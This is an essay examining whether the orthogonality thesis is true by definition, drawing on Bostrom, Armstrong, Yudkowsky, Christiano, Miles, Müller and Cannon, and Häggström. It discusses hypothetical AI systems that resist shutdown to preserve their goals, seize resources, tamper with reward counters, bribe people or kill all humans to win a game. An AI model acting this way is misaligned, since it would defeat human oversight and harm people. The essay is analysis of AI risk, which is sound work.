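# Does defining intelligence as goal achievement make the orthogonality thesis trivially true?

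## Bostrom's 2012 definition and the objection to it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with any level of intelligence could want almost anything, including things no human would think worth wanting. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is mostly a reply to the natural hope that a machine much more intelligent than people would come to want decent things because of its intelligence. Critics object that the thesis is true only because of how Bostrom defines "intelligence". If they are right, it is true by definition, like "no bachelor is married", and we can learn nothing from it about the minds that engineers might build.

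### Goals, paperclips and the wording of the thesis

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is filling in a tax return. Hardly anybody has a drive to do this, but it averts trouble that would interfere with what people do want. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will still tend to share many instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving.

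Bostrom's examples of odd final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. An agent with the last goal, known as a paperclip maximiser, is the standard example in the debate. It might study physics or run a company, but only as a way to make more paperclips.

Bostrom's thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." Orthogonal means at right angles, so we can picture a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible agent at every point. Bostrom then restates the thesis with two hedges, saying that "more or less any" level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less any" final goal.

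### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which can be called "instrumental intelligence". He chooses this definition because he wants to work out what different kinds of systems would do. A machine that forecasts and plans well can strongly influence the world whether or not its aims are sensible, and a definition that required sensible aims would exclude it.

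Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality for the same reason, since many philosophers apply "rationality" to ends as well as means. He borrows a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, although once Tuesday arrives he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. His argument requires only that the preference doesn't make the man unintelligent, since he could still compare surgeons, read the timetable and book his operation for a Tuesday as competently as anyone.

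Bostrom makes a similar argument about morality. Suppose that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them must feel moved to act on them. Bostrom argues that a machine might still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty a full understanding of those facts requires. His definition guarantees that such a machine would count as intelligent if it existed, but it doesn't establish whether anything can plan superbly without that faculty. Bostrom states the point conditionally, saying that the thesis could still be true if such an agent is possible.

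### The exceptions he allows

Bostrom attributes some gaps in the graph to "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for very complex motivations. For an agent to have goals at all, they may need to connect with how it makes decisions, which also takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence.

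When the book came out, Lincoln Cannon (2014), in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, compared the two versions of the thesis and found that the word "weak" had been dropped. He thinks the exceptions defeat the thesis, because a large range of goals cannot be combined with a large range of levels of intelligence, and many of the possible combinations would not last. This objection seems right if the thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It is less clear that it succeeds if the thesis says only "more or less any", because many of the excluded combinations pair a complicated goal with a mind too limited to hold it, and the debate is about very capable minds with simple goals. Cannon himself grants that final goals can vary much more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

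The exceptions also count a little against the charge of triviality. A statement that is true by definition, such as "No bachelor is married", needs no exceptions. If the thesis only spelled out what "intelligence" means, it is hard to see how limits on memory or the effects of self-modification could create exceptions to it.

### The objection, step by step

John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, makes the move from definition to thesis in a couple of sentences. Once we understand intelligence as sophisticated means-end reasoning, he writes, almost any degree of it is compatible with almost any set of goals. He means this as exposition. A critic can take the same inference, write out the steps and ask what is left of the thesis at the end:

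1. Intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals one has.
2. The definition of that skill does not mention what the goals are.
3. So no goal can count against an agent's intelligence.
4. So any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
5. So the thesis is true by definition and uninformative.

Steps 1 and 2 are a fair account of Bostrom, or near enough. He speaks of skill in prediction and planning rather than of success, which is prudent, since an agent whose only goal is to sit still would succeed every time. (Critics have also charged that the wider argument about AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, but that is a separate complaint.)

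Step 3 follows because, if an agent's score depends only on how well it predicts and plans, wanting paperclips does not in itself lower the score. A goal can still lower the score indirectly, as the wish to be stupid does, by making the agent's planning worse.

Step 4 does not follow, because a definition of intelligence is a rule for scoring agents and does not determine which agents can exist. Suppose skill is scored from 0 to 100, there are two final goals, A and B, and every possible design that reaches a skill of 70 ends up with goal B, whatever goal it began with. The definition still applies to every system in this world, and an agent with skill 90 and goal A would score 90 if one could exist. But no such agent is possible, so the orthogonality thesis is false there. The rival convergence thesis, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with one goal or one of a few, is true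 instead.

A definition can leave out a property without that property being free to vary. For example, the definition of an equilateral triangle mentions only its sides, but on a flat surface its angles must also be equal.

Danaher describes one way the real world might resemble the toy one, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 9* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book on the forum LessWrong. Some true beliefs might move anyone who holds them to act in a certain way. If so, and if greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, a superintelligence would have to have certain goals and could not have certain others. Bostrom replies that the worry disappears if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate. If Hume was wrong, an agent's standing desires might still outweigh the motivating beliefs, or high intelligence might not bring those particular beliefs with it. Both sides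 can have this argument while accepting Bostrom's definition, which would make no sense if the definition had already decided the matter.

### Where the objection still has force

Without step 4, step 5 is unsupported. But the critic is still right on one reading of the thesis. Bostrom uses the phrase "logically possible" in his footnote, and in the weakest sense of that phrase, a thing is possible whenever its description contains no contradiction. Given his definition, "a superb planner that wants only paperclips" contains none. On this reading, the thesis comes very close to being true by definition. The toy example does not count against it, because one can describe an agent with skill 90 and goal A without contradiction even in a world where no design produces one.

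But Bostrom needs more than this, and sometimes claims more. In his conclusion he writes that building a superintelligence that values nothing but the decimals of pi is "no less possible" than building one that values human welfare, and probably technically easier. This is a claim about engineering, and it may well be correct, but no definition of intelligence could establish it.

Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal...*, complains about this kind of slide. He finds the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to use it, and he suspects that they may not notice the switch. He tests the thesis against a list of supposed agents. One has circular preferences, preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Another wants as much phlogiston as possible, a substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things give off. Proponents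 told him that the agent with circular preferences is no counterexample, because circular preferences do not belong to the space of goals. Geraschenko expects that a sufficiently clever agent would find other goals untenable too. The thesis can therefore become trivial through the definition of "goal" as well as the definition of "intelligence". In the toy world, a defender could keep the thesis true by ruling that A was never a proper goal, but that would make the thesis useless.

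Whether the thesis is trivial also depends on the period it covers. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9* calls it trivially true on some interpretations and trivially false on others, and thinks the obviously true version is that a mind of any level could have any values at some instant. Arguments about dangerous AI need a machine that keeps the same goal as it continues to improve itself. The commenter points out that a system that wants paperclips for an afternoon is no great threat, since the cheapest way to get some quickly is to buy them. The toy example is about lasting pairings, because its designs may start with A and lose it as they improve, which the definition of planning skill doesn't rule out.

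Later defenders have mostly argued about which agents could exist. Stuart Armstrong discusses ideal agents in *General purpose intelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the space of possible designs in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*.

### A definition that does count some goals against an agent

Steps 2 and 3 hold for Bostrom's definition, but they do not hold for every definition of intelligence as goal achievement. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed what psychologists had written and boiled it down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This sounds much like Bostrom. They then turned it into a formula:

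Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and for the reward it receives, a number from 0 to 1.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
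- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score, which they call universal intelligence.

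IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power, gets the highest possible score.

The objection depends on whether the goal is set by the agent or the environment. Legg and Hutter decided against building the goal into the agent, because each agent would then have just one goal. Instead, the environment sends out rewards, and the agent's task is to collect as much as it can. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is tested in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for melting down a paperclip and 0 for leaving it alone. The maximiser may understand the game completely, but it leaves the paperclip alone and scores 0, while a reward-seeker with the same understanding scores 1. The maximiser will seek the reward only if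 it sees reward as a means to more paperclips, for example because it expects the examiners to give the best performers a paperclip factory.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, a fixed goal can lower an agent's score, so step 3 fails. An agent might plan superbly with the final goal of receiving as little reward as possible. It would be extremely intelligent by Bostrom's definition but would score lower on this measure than an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter rank the random agent lowest only among those "not actively trying to perform badly". No agent that gives up expected reward for the sake of paperclips can match AIXI's score, so their definition alone excludes some agents from the top of the scale, though an agent that always found reward useful for making paperclips could still reach it.

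The weights matter too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. The score also depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Since the environments supply the goals, choosing the weights also means choosing which goals count most.

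Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. They made the goal system part of the environment because this was simpler and enough for their purposes. With a separate goal system, one could score each agent by its own goal. This would bring the measure closer to Bostrom's definition, but it would also give the maximum score to the agent that only wants to sit still.

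## Replies about ideal agents, possible designs and buildable machines, 2012 to 2018

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong in 2012. The journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* published a revised version in 2013. He wrote mainly for philosophers who assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality and act on it, and he wanted them to argue for that assumption.

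Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally, and his exceptions are much like Bostrom's. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any agent to pursue efficiently. He also stops describing intelligence and goals as varying freely and asks only which agents could exist. Since one can always make an agent stupider, he only has to defend the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

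His definition of intelligence is close to Bostrom's, though he would have preferred the word "efficiency", and he cares about whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations. The charge of triviality therefore applies to him too. In the journal version, he admits that some readers, particularly those who believe there are no moral facts, may find the thesis too obvious to need defending. He answers that a surprising number of people deny it. András Kornai, for instance, started from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which argued that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being.

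People may deny a claim only because they use a word differently, so their denial doesn't show that the claim has content. But Gewirth's argument is about agents in general, so if it works, and if agents behave as it requires, a ruthless paperclip maximiser cannot exist, however we define "intelligence".

Armstrong argues for his version in three steps, which cover ideal agents, human-level AIs that people could build, and superhuman AIs that people could build.

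### Ideal agents

In the draft, Armstrong says that the thesis "seems trivially true" for agents with unlimited computing power. One can express any goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to make as high as possible. He takes AIXI to be the best possible maximiser of any utility function one gives it.

A commenter told him this was false. AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through its senses, and one can't simply give it a goal about the state of the world. It predicts its inputs by considering all the programs that might produce them, and these programs describe the world in very different ways, so there is no fixed place in them to look up the number of paperclips. One could connect a paperclip counter to the reward channel, but AIXI would then try to get a high reading, and tampering with the counter might work better than making paperclips.

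Armstrong thanked the commenter and rewrote the passage. In the journal version, he writes merely that the thesis "seems true" for ideal agents, and he considers only goals that one can measure and turn into a reward signal. He adds another ideal agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that works out what will happen and advises an obedient agent inside it.

A fact about how AIXI works undermined the argument without any change to the definition of intelligence. This happened in the case of unlimited computing power, where one would most expect the thesis to be true by definition. The correction doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that for each goal, some agent could have it, not that AIXI could have them all.

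Armstrong still calls the thesis "trivially true" for machines whose programmers supply the utility function as a separate part, since they could swap it for another. The thesis is trivial here because of how the machine is built, and someone would still have to show that such a machine could be made very capable. Neural networks and humans have no such part, so he also looks for arguments that don't rely on it.

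He first asks whether an efficient agent with a given goal, G, could exist in our world with limited computing power. Imagine that a super-agent like AIXI has goal G and designs a limited machine to pursue it. If the super-agent can succeed, the machine can exist. The weak point is the assumption that it can succeed. If there were no efficient design for G, the super-agent would find only the best of the inefficient ones.

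Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis must accept some strange consequences. For example, a human society that spent a million years and huge resources trying to design an efficient machine with goal G would have to fail. He acknowledges that these consequences all follow from the denial and only illustrate how strong it is. But the denial is a little weaker than the list suggests, because a critic needs only one impossible G, and it need not be a typical goal. A later essay, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, also objects that perfect rationality is computationally intractable in a complex world, so arguments from ideal agents do not address the question for agents of ordinary intelligence.

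### Human-level machines

An efficient agent with goal G might be possible even if nobody could build it. Armstrong next claims that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with more or less any final goal. He begins with the range of human goals, which includes those of religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If anyone has ever had a certain goal, a digital copy of that person's brain would have it too.

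To get beyond human goals, Armstrong considers what people will do under threat. Someone held at gunpoint will solve equations or put sharks into tanks, and is no less intelligent for it, even though their final goal is to avoid being shot. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one machine. One component checks whether the machine is making progress towards G and punishes the other, a human-level AI that wants above all to survive. The first component need not be clever, so G can be anything it can measure.

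One might doubt that this machine has G as a final goal, since its clever part has survival as its only goal. In a footnote, Armstrong informally defines an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the combined machine would do that. His argument therefore depends partly on how he defines "goal", which is the kind of reliance on definitions that Geraschenko criticized. A critic could insist that G is not the machine's final goal, but the machine would still behave as though it were.

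### Superhuman machines and the Oracle

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI. People would have to produce such a system through a process such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, which might not be able to reach every goal. He considers two claims against the thesis. Incompleteness is the claim that some goals are impossible for any superintelligence designed by humans. Convergence is the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but people usually argue about convergence.

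The rival theses can be trivial too. A commenter pointed out that human-designed superintelligences are bound to be a tiny part of all possible ones, so their goals would be a tiny part of all possible goals, which would make the convergence thesis true almost automatically. In the journal version, Armstrong specifies that a "small" set of goals is one smaller than the present range of human motivations. He also strengthens the incompleteness thesis so that it rules out large categories of goals.

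Armstrong's main argument against convergence is that designers would try to prevent it. Someone who wants a machine to pursue a goal G, and who suspects that intelligent machines tend to drift towards some other goal, will use every available method to stop the drift. Convergence requires all such attempts to fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers know about the danger. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some goals cannot be given to an intelligent machine than that nearly all cannot.

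He then argues from Oracles. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about what would happen if someone did a certain thing. The argument goes:

1. Suppose people can build an Oracle.
2. They can also build a human-level AI with goal G, by the previous step of the paper.
3. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions and asks the Oracle what each would lead to.
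4. It chooses the action that best achieves G.
5. The combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G.

So if no superintelligence could have goal G, nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds that hard to believe, because any superintelligence must already be able to predict the consequences of its actions. If convergence were true, only agents with certain goals could have this general skill, and they would lose it if their goals changed.

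I think this is his best argument, but it has gaps.

A believer in convergence could reply that the Oracle would also have the convergent goal and would bias its answers to serve it. Armstrong defines an Oracle as answering accurately, so such a machine would not be an Oracle, but then it is less obvious that people could build an Oracle. The human-level AI also has to think of the actions it asks about, and it might never think of the best ones.

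Armstrong still claims more than a definition could establish, namely that engineers could take the predicting part of a very capable machine and use it to pursue any goal. That claim could turn out to be false. In the journal version, he calls the question of which motivations people could code into an AI "mainly empirical" and says that his results do not "prove" the thesis for machines people could build. For those machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little.

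### Two more comments on the draft

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, suggested how all AIs that improve themselves beyond a certain level might converge on the same goal. To get past that level, an AI might need "philosophical ability", meaning something like the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise. The same ability might reliably lead an agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one.

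Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough about how philosophy works to say that this is likely, and that he was trying to show only that convergence is very unlikely, not impossible. Dai thought "very unlikely" was still too strong. Armstrong then tried to reconstruct Dai's reasoning from an earlier post, as the argument that some ways of making decisions are objectively worse than others, so perhaps one is objectively best. He objected that some systems of mathematical axioms are also worse than others, because they contradict themselves, but it doesn't follow that one system is best. He also thought that philosophers had made progress on how to make better decisions given a goal, but none on how to have better goals. He conceded, though, that Dai had given an argument and that it was some small evidence for convergence.

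If Dai is right, the real world is like the toy world in which every sufficiently skilled design ends up with goal B, and Armstrong's definition of intelligence can't rule that out.

Another commenter on the draft did call the thesis trivial, but based this on our ignorance about a system rather than on a definition of intelligence. The commenter argued that the thesis is correct only in the sense that we can't attribute any qualities to a system we know nothing about, and that it "dissolves" once we say what kind of system we mean. For example, an AI that reaches adult human level by absorbing human culture would also absorb human ideas about which goals are stupid.

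This is a fair criticism of one section of the draft, where Armstrong based his argument on how little was known about AI and predicted that the thesis would narrow as methods became known. He left that section out of the journal version. The criticism is less fair to the rest of the paper, because learning that one kind of AI tends to pick up human goals would not show that no other kind could have strange ones. Armstrong accepts that it would tell us a lot about which goals are likely. He writes that a specific team will build the first AIs by specific methods, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

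### The paid agent and the agent that wants paperclips

In Arbital's article on the thesis, Yudkowsky separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, at least one possible agent design pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself properly, and that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

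He explains the strong form with a thought experiment. If aliens offered to pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, and we wouldn't forget to eat in the meantime. The strong form implies that an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as a superintelligence that makes them for pay.

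The comparison also shows how the strong form could be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from realising how pointless they were, and this defect also limited its intelligence. The superintelligence paid to make paperclips would not need the defect, so it could plan better than the agent that wanted them.

Yudkowsky means the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". He defines the difficulty of a goal as only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve it. If it is especially hard for an agent to make sure that it keeps wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wants them, that counts against the thesis. A defender can't explain this away by saying that paperclips turned out to be a less tractable goal than we thought. Yudkowsky's intention doesn't by itself make the thesis empirical, but he does describe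 what would prove it wrong.

His arguments for it vary in strength. One is that the space of possible minds is so large that, for almost any goal you can think of, some mind must have it. Yudkowsky admits that a sceptic could say a similar argument shows that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and that such minds might be weak or defective. Geraschenko compares it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the argument only to weaken the assumption that all AIs want the same things, and that others on his list establish more.

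One of these is about stability. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to be murdered. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to change its goal, since it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. In the discussion on Arbital, Geraschenko answered that this shows that agents will try to preserve their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. That seems right, and the strong form of the thesis requires that they can.

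### Ninety-nine per cent

Arbital let readers record how confident they were in a claim, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was surprised by how many were almost certain of this one. He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included those that used a stupid search with vast computing power. If the agents also had to be efficient, he thought 99% confidence was "clearly crazy".

Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had been thinking of a stricter standard, in which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as the agents become more advanced. If 50% efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis at least "very likely", but he still thought 99% confidence in it was much too high.

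Christiano gave several examples of how it might fail:

- An agent may contain many internal processes that tend to spread at the expense of its overall goal. Keeping them in check takes effort, and an agent that just wants to expand its own influence might be able to spend less on it.
- Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise what comes in through the senses. Redirecting them towards something in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. (This is related to the trouble that Armstrong had with AIXI.)
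- It may be impossible to do most of an agent's thinking without reference to its goal. Agents with complicated goals would then have to do slightly more work than agents with simple ones.

These would be bad news, because he thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be the goal that didn't fit. But a small loss of efficiency would not be a disaster. In his rough model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two. He estimated that a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time.

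None of these doubts depends on what "intelligence" means. Christiano thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. That argument doesn't show anything about efficiency.

### Calling the machine something else

Some philosophers prefer what Arbital's article calls "thick" definitions of intelligence, which require an agent's ends to be reasonable. By such a definition, a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent. Yudkowsky answers that if the maximiser can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, it doesn't matter what we call it, because a new definition wouldn't make it any less powerful.

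Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave much the same answer in a 2018 video. He had previously described a very powerful machine whose only final goal was to collect stamps, and viewers had objected that anything so single-minded would be stupid. Miles starts his reply with Hume's distinction between statements about how things are and how they ought to be. To get from "It is snowing" to "I ought to put on a coat", you also need a statement such as "I ought to stay alive". Miles uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to answer factual questions, such as what would happen if I did this, and so to choose actions that serve one's goals.

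Beliefs can be stupid because they don't fit the evidence, and actions can be stupid because they don't serve one's goals. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid if you want to stay warm, but may be sensible if you have just come out of a sauna. An instrumental goal can be stupid too, like looking for a pogo stick when you want to reach a distant town. But Miles says final goals can't be stupid, because there is nothing further to judge them against. Collecting stamps seems stupid to us because it would be a bad way to get what humans want.

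Some viewers had complained that Miles defined intelligence to include only reasoning about facts, and that a truly intelligent being would need complex goals. Miles replies that they can use the word however they like, but if the machine outwits everyone who tries to stop it and turns the world into stamps, they will die whether or not they call it intelligent.

This is a good answer to a dispute about words. Someone who says that the stamp collector isn't "really" intelligent has given no reason to think it would be less dangerous. But the answer assumes that a machine could outwit everyone and still have collecting stamps as its only goal. A critic who thinks any machine that capable would have abandoned this goal is disputing that assumption rather than the word, and needs a different answer.

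Miles's reply to that critic is weaker. He asks what it would mean for the thesis to be false, and how good a machine would have to be at predicting stamps before it started to care about feeding the hungry. Dai, Yudkowsky and Christiano had all described ways the thesis could be false. If there were no such ways, the viewers would be right to suspect that he had made it true by definition.

Miles makes a similar mistake about changes of goal. He says that, apart from some bizarre edge cases, agents don't want to change their final goals, and that if you rationally want to change a goal, it wasn't a final goal. The first claim is a prediction about how agents behave, and the Gandhi example gives it some support. The second lets him dismiss counterexamples to that prediction. If a machine wanted stamps for their own sake, became more intelligent and then chose to give them up, he could say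 that stamps had never been its final goal.

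## Müller and Cannon's two meanings of intelligence and the replies, 2021 and 2022

Miles's viewers thought he used the word "intelligence" too narrowly. Müller and Cannon (2021), two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, made a similar objection more carefully in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which appeared in the journal *Ratio* online in 2021 and in print in 2022. They argue that people who warn of catastrophe from AI use "intelligence" in two senses, and that these people's argument fails once we distinguish them.

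They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI might bring about human extinction.

They call step 1 the singularity claim. Step 2 is the orthogonality thesis without its hedges.

In step 1, they take "intelligence" to mean something like human intelligence, only more of it. Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest, and thinking about what to aim for is presumably one of those domains. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In step 2, they take the word to mean instrumental intelligence, the skill at finding means to given ends that Bostrom had defined in 2012. They think each step is true when read in its own sense. But an argument that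 changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid. (Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but some feathers are dark.)

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but deny that it helps to show that AI is dangerous. They never say that the thesis is true by definition, so their objection differs from the charge of triviality, but the two are related. If the thesis is easy to accept for instrumental intelligence because the definition leaves out anything that might interfere with a goal, we can't assume that it still holds once the definition includes those things.

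Müller and Cannon answer that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part. This seems right, because whatever else general intelligence requires might restrict the goals an agent can have. Similarly, people of any height can be good at chess, but it doesn't follow that people of any height can be both good chess players and jockeys.

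### One meaning for both steps

Repairing the argument would require using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Müller and Cannon try general intelligence first. They argue that people can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was pointless and stop. A machine that far outperforms people should be able to do the same. They write that saving the thesis would require saying that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would never revise a goal as a result, or would revise it but not act on the new one. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

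This reply infers too much from the fact that people sometimes abandon odd goals. Their doing so shows only that intelligence allows such a change, not that it compels one. A defender of the thesis needs only one possible agent that reflects as well as we do and still wants paperclips.

They then try instrumental intelligence, which makes the singularity claim harder to support. Programs such as AlphaZero already play board games far better than people do without threatening anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine that realises it could win more games with more computing power and electricity. Müller and Cannon add that it might conclude that killing everyone was the safest plan. To reason this way, the machine would have to go beyond what they call the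 "frame" of the game, the range of things it treats as relevant. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a dangerous machine would have to be like the general. They ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to winning would not also realise that it should reflect on whether to want to win.

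The general is a poor example because she wants to win the war throughout. She gives up an instrumental goal for a higher-level one, and Bostrom's definition covers that kind of skill. The adult at the chessboard is a better example, but reflection could lead to a different choice. When Müller and Cannon invited comments on the paper online, one reader pointed out that another parent might decide that children must learn how hard the world is, and play to win.

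### Fourteen thoughts about Go

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the program AlphaGo, whose goal is to win at Go. They say the standard argument allows it to think that it can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it has a better chance of reaching its goals the more it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans because this would improve its chances of winning.

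They then list ten thoughts that the argument supposedly puts out of its reach:

- It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery.
- I am responsible for what I do.
- If I dominated the world, I would be suppressing others, who might suffer and lose their rights.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
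- Stabbing people hurts them, so I should avoid it, other things being equal.
- Some things matter more than my winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- The greatest overall utility is better than the least.

Müller and Cannon find the line between the two lists arbitrary. It would be, but accepting the orthogonality thesis doesn't require drawing that line. The second list also mixes very different things. The idea that dominating the world would make others suffer is partly a prediction, and a machine able to plan the conquest of the world would almost certainly make that prediction.

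The mathematician Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that "accessible" has two meanings. A claim is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so all ten thoughts are weakly accessible to it. But more intelligence can make a false claim less strongly accessible. For example, a very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but will not conclude that it is.

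Häggström applies this to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. For a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the killing didn't change the number of wins, its utility would be exactly zero, so the machine would correctly reject the claim. But this depends on what "utility" means. In the online discussion, one of the authors explained that by overall utility they meant pleasure and pain, as in Jeremy Bentham's moral philosophy. Häggström considers a similar reading later in his paper. On that reading, he accepts that the machine could work out that the claim was true, but he sees no reason why it would care.

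So concluding that a claim is true is also different from acting on it. Readers of the paper made much the same point. One of them wrote that the thesis is about what an agent wants, and that an agent can consider any proposition without being moved by it. One of the authors had said that, on their interpretation, the thesis rules out even considering whether a world with more pleasure is better. Bostrom's wording doesn't require that interpretation, and without it the list of ten thoughts doesn't count against the thesis.

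Another reader considered the fourteen thoughts from a human's point of view. Suppose you are certain that everyone else is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free if White wins a certain game of Go but will be tortured forever if Black wins. You would understand all the thoughts about honour and promises, and you would still bribe the player with the black stones to lose. This shows that moral understanding need not get in the way of ruthless play, but it doesn't show that a mind like yours could want to win at Go for its own sake, because your final goal would be to save the prisoners. Yudkowsky's example of the agent paid to make paperclips has the same limit.

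### Two assumptions that might save the argument

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that could save the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If relativism were true, there would be nothing to discover by reflecting on goals, and even a general intelligence could want anything. They object that a relativist who warns about extinction can only mean that it is bad by the relativist's own standards, and could not discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. They add that nobody who makes the argument has stated or justified this assumption.

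Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts that there are objective moral truths yet discusses ethics almost every day. The thesis also doesn't need relativism, because one can believe both that some goals really are better than others and that a very intelligent machine might not care.

The other assumption is that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, so that it would know its goal was wrong and keep pursuing it. Müller and Cannon ask whether such insight is possible, a question philosophers have long disagreed about. They also ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. But a machine that ignores morality may still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. They think the assumption would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, but it would be more natural to say that it supports the thesis,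 since a brilliant machine that knows its goal is wrong and pursues it anyway is an example of what is possible under the thesis.

### How a machine would judge a change of goal

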